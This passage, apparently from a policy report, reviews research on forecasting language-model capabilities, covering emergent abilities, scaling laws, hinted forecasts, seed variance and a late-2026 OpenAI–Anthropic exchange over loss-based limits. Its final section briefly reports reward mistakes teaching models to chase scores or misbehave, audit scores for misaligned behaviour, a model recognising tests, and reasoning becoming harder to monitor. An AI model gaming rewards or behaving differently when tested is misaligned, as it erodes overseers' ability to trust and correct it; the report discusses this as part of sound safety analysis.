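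One objection to all these curves is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. An ability is commonly called emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, a smooth record on small models is no reassurance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tasks require a model to get a long series of steps right, and the usual metric gives no credit for an answer with even one mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. The table shows this chance for 20 steps.

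| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | about 0.1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the model improves steadily from 14 correct steps to almost 20. A researcher who looked only at complete answers would see it go from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success will usually score zero on 100 questions. The researcher then cannot tell an improving model from an incapable one.

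Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when scored by exact answers. When the researchers counted how many tokens in each answer were wrong, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance.

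Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that had been used to document emergence. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only when the output exactly matches the target text, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

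The mathematical model is a simplification, and the researchers acknowledge that the steps in an answer are not independent. Lawmakers may also have good reason to focus on complete answers. An attacker who must get 20 steps right gains little from a model that manages 18, so for safety purposes the jump from 12% to 82% is real. But a forecaster can predict this jump by tracking the accuracy of single steps and calculating the chance of completing all 20. The calculation needs precise inputs, because raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 96% raises the chance of complete success from 36% to 44%.

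Other researchers dispute how much the metric explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using two continuous metrics as well as accuracy. Performance on all three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which jumps remained under other metrics. It also questions the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the cut-off even though the last step is plainly a jump.

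The metric argument therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Forecasters can work without a complete explanation if they can find something measurable in small models that changes before the visible jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming an ability is emergent, researchers look for such early changes, use continuous scores, separate easy questions from hard ones and vary the prompts.

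Continuous scores solve only part of the problem, because a law may set its threshold on ordinary accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. In later work on such tests, Schaeffer and colleagues hoped that others would design tests whose results scaling laws can predict.

### Hints that make small models informative

The most impressive recent evidence comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for forecasting ordinary test scores. The paper starts with the problem of models that all score close to zero. A forecaster who sees scores of 1%, 1% and 2% has almost nothing to extrapolate from, because curves that soon rise sharply and curves that stay flat fit those scores about equally well.

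Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. Each problem comes with a worked solution, and the researchers give the model some of it as a hint. They developed three ways of doing this:

- In truncation, the model sees the first part of the solution, such as the first 30%, and has to finish it.
- In masking, the model sees the whole solution with a random share of the words blanked out.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model helps to choose each token. The researchers add the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by the hint level, to the scores of the model under test.

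All three leave the original test unchanged when the hint level is zero. As the level rises, even weak models begin to solve problems, and their scores climb smoothly. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored 0.5% to 2% without hints. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

More help turned out to affect scores in much the same way as more compute. The researchers could therefore describe both with a single formula, which they call a joint law:

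score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), H is the hint level, and σ is the standard S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is a minimum score that even very weak models get, and A and B are the top and bottom of the S-shaped curve. Compute and hints enter the same sum, so a given increase in the hint level has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, for example, raising the hint level by 0.5 would raise the score as much as training with ten times the compute.

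Hints make the forecast possible because they let the small models produce scores along the whole curve, including the steep part they could not reach unaided. The forecaster fits the joint law to all these scores, then predicts the large model's score by setting the hint level to zero and entering that model's compute.

The main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models that differ mainly in scale, with training compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The researchers predicted that score to within 3 points by using logit mixing on models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Raising the compute limit a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, still left it 12 points too low, so logit mixing helped far more here than larger test runs did.

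The researchers also tried truncation and masking on post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. They tested them on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across the families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, a standard law fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

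For a legal rule, the direction of these errors matters as much as their size. The standard law underestimated the largest Delphi model and greatly overestimated the Qwen2.5 model, so a regulator could not have corrected both errors by adding a fixed margin. The hinted forecasts from masking and truncation also erred in opposite directions for forecasts extending more than about ten times ahead on Delphi. The researchers averaged the two to cancel some of the error, which worked well on these models but might not on others.

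The method needs a good deal of preparation. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the small Delphi models three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Over nine forecasts based on different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used one run at each size. Repeating the small runs costs little compared with training the final model, so a regulator could reasonably expect it of a large developer. Logit mixing also requires a capable teacher model that divides text into tokens in the same way. For the four post-trained families, the researchers improvised by using a model from within each family as the teacher, and the forecasts were poor.

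### Forecasts after training has begun

Worked solutions can also help a developer revise its forecast early in a training run. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's solution and record, at each token, measurements such as how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's choice is among its five most likely options. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it. The researchers combine ten measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible proxy metrics, then choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of the run.

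They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using only the first 80,000 steps of training, they predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But on five of the ten tests, one of these simpler forecasts was more accurate, and a developer could not have known in advance which five.

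In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast capabilities. They trained it on 144 past runs, then gave it the first 20% of a new run and had it predict the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law, even though only the standard law was given the model's actual future loss.

The network also gives a range, which a regulator would need to decide whether a forecast was wrong. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Most of the other methods have no comparable record. Krajewski and colleagues say they focused on average errors and did not produce calibrated ranges.

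These methods need results from the training run itself, so they cannot support a rule that applies before training. They could give early warning that a model is on track to exceed its forecast. In the OLMo test, the warning would have come after about 6% of training.

### What the tests leave out

The researchers acknowledge that nearly all their tests used established benchmarks with known answers, and hints and proxy metrics also require worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to write problems that have clear, verified solutions but that leading models cannot already solve. For some dangerous abilities, such as making a biological weapon, a full set of worked solutions would itself be dangerous to keep. The team suggests that hints could work for hacking tests, by replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, but has not tried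 this. This approach could also save money, because a single attempt at one British government hacking test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model.

The models in these tests were also much smaller than those that the laws are about.

| Study | Compute of the largest model predicted | Compared with the largest run used for the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | about 4 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 12 tests |
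| van Adrichem and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 times | under 3 points, 1 test |
| Bhagia and colleagues | about 4 × 10^23 FLOP | about 200 times | 4.2 points on average, 8 tests |

The EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 25 times the compute used in the largest of these runs, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047 is about 250 times. The smooth trends may well continue to that scale, but the published evidence cannot settle whether they do. Developers have private results from larger models that could.

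Almost all these results also come from tests on models that already existed, with GPT-4's forecasts the main exception. The researchers hid the large model's score from the formula, but they could still choose which benchmarks, families and formulas to report. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, for example, leaves out of its main results any combination of family and test on which every model scored zero, because predicting it would be trivial. A developer would not know beforehand that its planned model would score zero. This is a good reason to value registered predictions even when they are few. Broader surveys are less encouraging. Patel and colleagues cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues (2025) that only about 39% of scaling laws for downstream tasks extrapolate reliably.

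Finally, a controlled family of models differs from a commercial product. The Delphi models share one training recipe, and Krajewski et al. kept the ratio of data to model size fixed for their main forecasts. When they switched to training data with little code or mathematics, scores on those subjects fell to the level of guessing. Krajewski et al. and Gadre et al. also tested their models right after pretraining, without the post-training that a developer would do before release.

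## The case that some capabilities cannot be forecast

Two papers from 2022 began the dispute over whether developers can foresee what a larger model will be able to do. The first, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic), pointed out that pretraining loss falls predictably, while specific abilities can appear without warning. Its main example was arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

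Ganguli and colleagues compared forecasting a model's performance with forecasting the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season. A model's loss is an average over a huge range of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one small task jumps. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability, as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not, and gave dozens of examples. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. Some techniques also worked only at scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its maths only in models trained with about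 10^23 FLOP or more, so a developer who tried the technique on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

The strongest example for this view is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers, who knew the model best, suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested a different design. They misjudged the fix, since Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

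Wei and colleagues also anticipated the argument that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual progress look sudden. On six emergent tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with scale, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this trend did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### Abrupt, unpredicted or unpredictable

When people call an ability emergent, they may mean that it appeared abruptly, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody could have predicted it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

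An abrupt change can be predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper rightly presents this as a counterexample to the view that emergence comes only from the choice of metric. But a developer who knows how many layers the task requires can rule out the ability in a planned model that has fewer.

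Even an ability that grows gradually can surprise people if nobody looked for it. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models became better at recommending products as the models grew. Researchers did not usually test this ability.

The claim that nobody could have predicted an ability is the hardest to prove, because it covers every method available at the time, including those nobody tried. It also matters most for penalties. How suddenly an ability appears affects how much safety margin a rule needs, but a forecaster is fully excused only if no available method could have avoided the error.

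### How often a simple trend fits

A list of striking jumps does not show how common they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the experiments of Gadre and colleagues, who had accurately forecast an average over 17 tasks, and looked at 46 tasks one at a time. They asked whether scores followed a simple formula:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. If the formula holds, scores plotted against the transformed x lie on a straight line. They came close to doing so on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores worsened with scale, changed direction, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

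Seemingly minor choices could also change the trend. Researchers who compare models trained on different data must measure their loss on the same text. CoQA tests how well models answer questions in a conversation. When researchers measured loss on text from C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the order reversed, although the models and their answers were the same.

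Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with another group's on ten tasks that both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in the other group's. The two set-ups differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's results showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer can avoid some of these problems by fixing the test conditions in advance and training small models that cover a wide enough range of losses.

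Patel and colleagues cite the 39% figure as the share of scaling laws that extrapolate reliably, but the study it comes from measured how well one kind of formula fitted existing results and made no forecasts. The study's "breakthrough" tasks are those that an S-shaped curve describes better, and Bhagia and colleagues used such a curve to forecast scores. The figure may therefore understate how many tasks a good forecaster could predict. It could also overstate the number, since a formula can fit past results closely and still forecast badly. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and expected that better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties.

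Hu and colleagues, a team that includes Lourie and Cho, have since worked on such techniques. They argue that no simple family of curves can describe tasks on which scores may rise, level off or fall. Their neural network, which learns the patterns from past training runs, forecast scores more accurately than a standard S-shaped curve. Irregular trends may therefore be predictable, although the network can make a forecast only once a training run has begun.

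Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the trouble with small models to poor tuning. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The researchers fitted a law for pretraining loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings.

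A large developer can easily remove this error, since 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters take about as much compute as one run with a billion. But tuning does not make long extrapolations safe. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data and then diverged, because each sample gave a different estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. Better tuning also improves only the forecast of loss, so predicting a test score from loss remains as uncertain as before.

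### How wrong answers make scores harder to predict

That step is particularly difficult for multiple-choice tests. In their later paper, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on individual questions correlated with training compute at each stage of scoring. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the listed wrong answers, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

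How a model splits probability among the wrong answers can determine whether it gets a question right, and the effects need not cancel out over a whole test. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on each of 100 four-choice questions. If it spreads the rest evenly among the three wrong answers on 70 questions, and puts 45% on a single wrong answer on the other 30, it scores 70. A second model that spreads the rest evenly on only 50 questions scores 50. Both models have the same average probability on the right answer, so a forecaster who predicted that average perfectly could not tell which would score higher.

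Partial credit does not solve the problem either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which rewards confidence in the right answer and penalises confidence in wrong ones. It tracked compute better than accuracy did, but it also depends on the probabilities assigned to wrong answers, so it tracked compute much less closely than the probability of the right answer alone. This significantly qualifies an earlier paper led by Schaeffer, which attributed many apparent jumps to the choice of metric.

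A forecaster could try to predict the probability a model assigns to every wrong answer on every question. The researchers found some support for this approach, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute grew. But among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

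Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on eight multiple-choice tests with an average error of about 4 points, without modeling each wrong answer separately. So scores on a whole test can be fairly predictable, at least within a family of similar models, even when results on single questions are not. The explanation also does not apply to tasks on which a model writes its own answer or program, because these have no fixed list of wrong answers. It is a good reason for lawmakers not to base a threshold on a multiple-choice test, but much weaker evidence that nobody can forecast an ability such as hacking.

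### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Some jumps remain even when researchers use continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports results from more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K's school maths problems in English and in Chinese.

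Models with the same loss got similar scores, whether they were small and had trained for a long time or large and had trained briefly. The researchers therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack.

This finding helps forecasters as well as sceptics. Loss is the easiest part of a model's performance to predict, so anyone who knows the loss at which an ability appears can estimate how much compute it will take. But the estimate is very sensitive to that threshold. Under the illustrative scaling law from the previous section, in which loss falls from 2.5 at 10^20 FLOP towards a floor of 1.5, a model would reach a loss of 2.2 at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 2.1 would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much. An error of 0.1 in the threshold could therefore mean that an ability expected in this generation of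 models arrives in a later one.

A forecaster also has to locate the threshold before any model has crossed it, and newer methods have made progress on this. Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to forecast a score on GSM8K from models that could barely solve a problem unaided, although models had seemed to learn nothing on that test until their loss fell far enough. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trains small models further on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and uses that shift to predict where it would appear without the extra training. The forecasts worked for thresholds at up to four times the compute of the models used to make them. The researchers do not know whether the extra training speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability it already had, and they caution that the method may not transfer to other settings.

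These methods remove much of the error for a named test with known answers, but not the error that comes from changing the training data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. A loss threshold of 2.2 in one company's experiments may correspond to a different number at another company, or to no single number. Developers often improve their data between generations, so even a company's own past thresholds may be unreliable for its next model.

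### Identical runs with different results

The most direct evidence of forecasting error that nobody could avoid before training comes from training the same model many times with different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Researchers who study scaling usually train only one model of each size, so they do not see how much the seed matters.

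Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error.

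This evidence can support both sides of the dispute. The jump in a single run is real and does not depend on the metric, but the probability of a successful run can change smoothly. A researcher who trained one model per size might see steady improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds.

The researchers found a similar split in a language model. They randomised the upper part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and retrained it with 80 random seeds on news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored close to zero because they could not answer in the required format, while another group matched or beat random guessing. Their training losses did not split this way, so an accurate forecast of loss would not have revealed which runs would fail. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format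 with every seed.

When a model's score depends on the random seed used in training, the best forecast may be a set of probabilities instead of a single score. Suppose 30% of runs would score 80 and the rest would score 10. The average is 31, a score that no run would get. The best forecast before training is a 30% chance of 80 and a 70% chance of 10, and the developer could not predict which score a run would get by fitting curves.

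Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in ordinary pretraining. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. The improvement was abrupt in each run and coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Copying the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

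The best counterargument is that larger models learned the tasks earlier and more reliably, so a frontier model will probably learn any simple skill whatever its seed. But regulators care most about abilities that a new model can only just learn, and whether a frontier model learns those may depend on its seed, as it did for small Pythia models learning to repeat a sequence. Testing this would require training a frontier model many times, which would be prohibitively expensive, so the size of the effect in frontier models remains uncertain.

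Developers may be able to detect some of this variation once training has begun. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to copy repeated sequences. The forecasts relied on an internal component that forms before the ability does. They came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run, while a forecast from training loss gave 50 steps' warning. The forecast ranges, designed to contain the true time in 90% of runs, contained it in all 15 runs set aside for testing. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to two new set-ups, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs respectively.

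Howe also found that, in an artificial language where the early component was useful for another purpose, the warning gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop the copying ability. Requiring a second signal removed the false alarms. This is a small study by an independent researcher, and it covers abilities whose internal precursors scientists already know. It suggests that a checkpoint during training could reduce the error from random seeds, but a forecast made before training would still contain all of that error.

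### From a loss to a named ability

A law that aims to prevent a particular danger needs more than an accurate forecast of a model's loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its models' log-perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart's vertical axis. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark and supports publishing perplexity, but warns that it captures at most half of what makes a model capable.

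Yudkowsky's remark is largely fair as a description of what people predicted, though it doesn't address what they could have predicted. OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-4's programming scores is a partial exception, but it was based on compute and covered one set of exercises that the company had chosen in advance. Nobody had worked out a general method for predicting abilities from loss.

Overall loss is a poor predictor of specific capabilities. If only one token in 100,000 of the test text depended on a particular dangerous skill, and a model's loss on those tokens fell by 2, the model would assign the right tokens about seven times the probability. Its overall loss would fall by only 0.00002. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss very accurately, to within 0.7%, but on a loss of 2.2 that is an error of about 0.015, several hundred times the change that the new skill would cause.

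Models with the same loss can also have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 did. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities too, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the best attempt so far to map the order in which language models learn skills. They tested nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks at many points during pretraining. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between two models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and arithmetic with several steps came much later. Tasks that combined two skills, such as changing a verb's form and then putting it in capitals, usually came after the separate skills.

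The researchers also predicted how scores on combined tasks would change during training, without using the scores on the task they were predicting. They compared each model's internal activity on different tasks, assuming it would learn similar tasks at similar times. Their predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that learning follows an order, but the method cannot yet forecast a new ability. It uses internal activity from examples that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task to some extent. The analysis also left out tasks on which scores barely changed, most of which had stayed at zero. A regulator trying to anticipate a model's first successful cyberattack would want forecasts for exactly that kind of task. The consistent order might still serve as a warning, since a model that has learned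 all the component skills of an attack is more likely to be close to combining them.

If lawmakers can name a danger, a developer can write a test for it, measure the component skills and forecast a score. But no forecasting method helps with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that language models accept any input on any subject, so developers may not know most of what a model can do even after training it. A company could therefore accurately forecast its model's score on every listed benchmark and still build a model with a dangerous ability that none of them tests.

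## How far post-training moves a model beyond its forecast

Most of the accurate forecasts of the past few years were for base models. Reinforcement learning, tools, better prompts and more computing time per answer can later raise a model's scores as much as a large increase in pretraining compute would. These additions don't change the recorded pretraining loss, because researchers measure it on the base model.

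Forecasts based only on pretraining compute tend to underestimate the finished product's capabilities. The developer decides how much post-training to do, so whether anyone could have predicted the difference is a separate question.

### How a finished base model improves

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to good grades more likely. A model trained this way on maths and programming learns to write out long chains of reasoning, check them and start again when they fail.

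Other methods don't change the model's parameters. A program that runs code removes arithmetic mistakes, a search engine supplies missing facts, and a scaffold (software that lets the model plan, act and retry) helps it finish longer tasks. These methods can affect performance enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation.

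More computing time per answer helps a model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that completes a hacking task 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts suit hacking particularly well because an attacker can usually tell which one worked. They help less when nobody can check the answers, because someone still has to pick the right one out of 20.

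The usual scaling law's only input is pretraining compute, so it gives the same forecast for every product built on one base model, however each was post-trained. A forecaster can do better by fitting the law to finished models, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with the Qwen and Gemma families. But the forecast then assumes that the next model will get much the same post-training as the last ones.

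Adding the compute for reinforcement learning to the pretraining total doesn't solve the problem, because models learn from the two kinds of training at very different rates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits of information from one token of pretraining text, or about 11 once it knows how common each token is. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it. Those few bits can still matter a lot if they concern exactly the skill a developer wants, so there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio for converting one kind of compute into the other.

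Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure post-training gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), written before the first reasoning models. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. From published results, they estimated that this factor was more than five for most of the techniques they surveyed and more than twenty for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

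Gains of that size would change scores by much more than the typical error in forecasting base models, which was 2 to 4 points for the best methods. Under the formula that Krajewski and colleagues used to relate scores to compute, with α again set at 0.2, a model forecast to score 40% would score 51% after a fivefold gain and 60% after a twentyfold one.

The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest. A technique that gives a fivefold gain on the test it was designed for may give a much smaller gain elsewhere, and combining two such techniques won't necessarily give a 25-fold gain. Reinforcement learning also now costs far more than fine-tuning did then, and it has brought larger gains.

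### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued in public over how well pretraining loss indicates a model's abilities. OpenAI's Pachocki began the exchange on 22 November by publishing the company's loss curve and proposing "common limits". KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that developers would agree not to pass a set perplexity level until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a named milestone. They would then set the next limit.

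Pachocki's case rests partly on perplexity, which OpenAI has measured the same way for years, whereas benchmarks go out of date as models reach the top scores. On a set of the company's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki associates the first figure with fluent conversation, the second with useful step-by-step reasoning and the third with breakthroughs on open mathematical problems. Pachocki sees most other techniques as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

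If that is right, a forecast of loss at least gives a limit on what post-training can achieve. But Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what models can do without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz infers from the curve that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

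Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the figures below. Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the same scores for OpenAI's models.

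| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have excluded GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

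Outsiders cannot easily check the scores. Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ECI, according to an online profile, *Epoch AI*. But the objection looks sound, because the gaps within each company are wide and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the main point.

Anthropic's more recent models fit Pachocki's view better. In the figures that 机器之心 reports, the score rose as loss fell from Claude Fable 5 (loss 0.250, score 169.9) to Fable 5.2 (0.237, 179.4) to an unreleased model from November (0.225, 186.3). The fit is still loose, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 points more than an unreleased August model despite a slightly higher loss. Loss seems to be a fair guide to the score only while a developer's post-training methods change slowly.

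Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss and give up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each would raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. By contrast, a company that wanted to look weaker on a broad index of abilities would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. A law that penalised inaccurate forecasts of loss would have a similar weakness, because a developer could adjust the measurement until it matched the forecast.

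The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to put more reinforcement learning into smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in a single reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In automated audits of four models that went through post-training at the same time, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising tests. But OpenAI has found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor.

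A limit on loss would make forecasting harder, whichever kind of training is more dangerous, because it would fix the one quantity researchers can predict well and push developers to compete on quantities that are harder to predict.

### Loss and ability speeding up at different times

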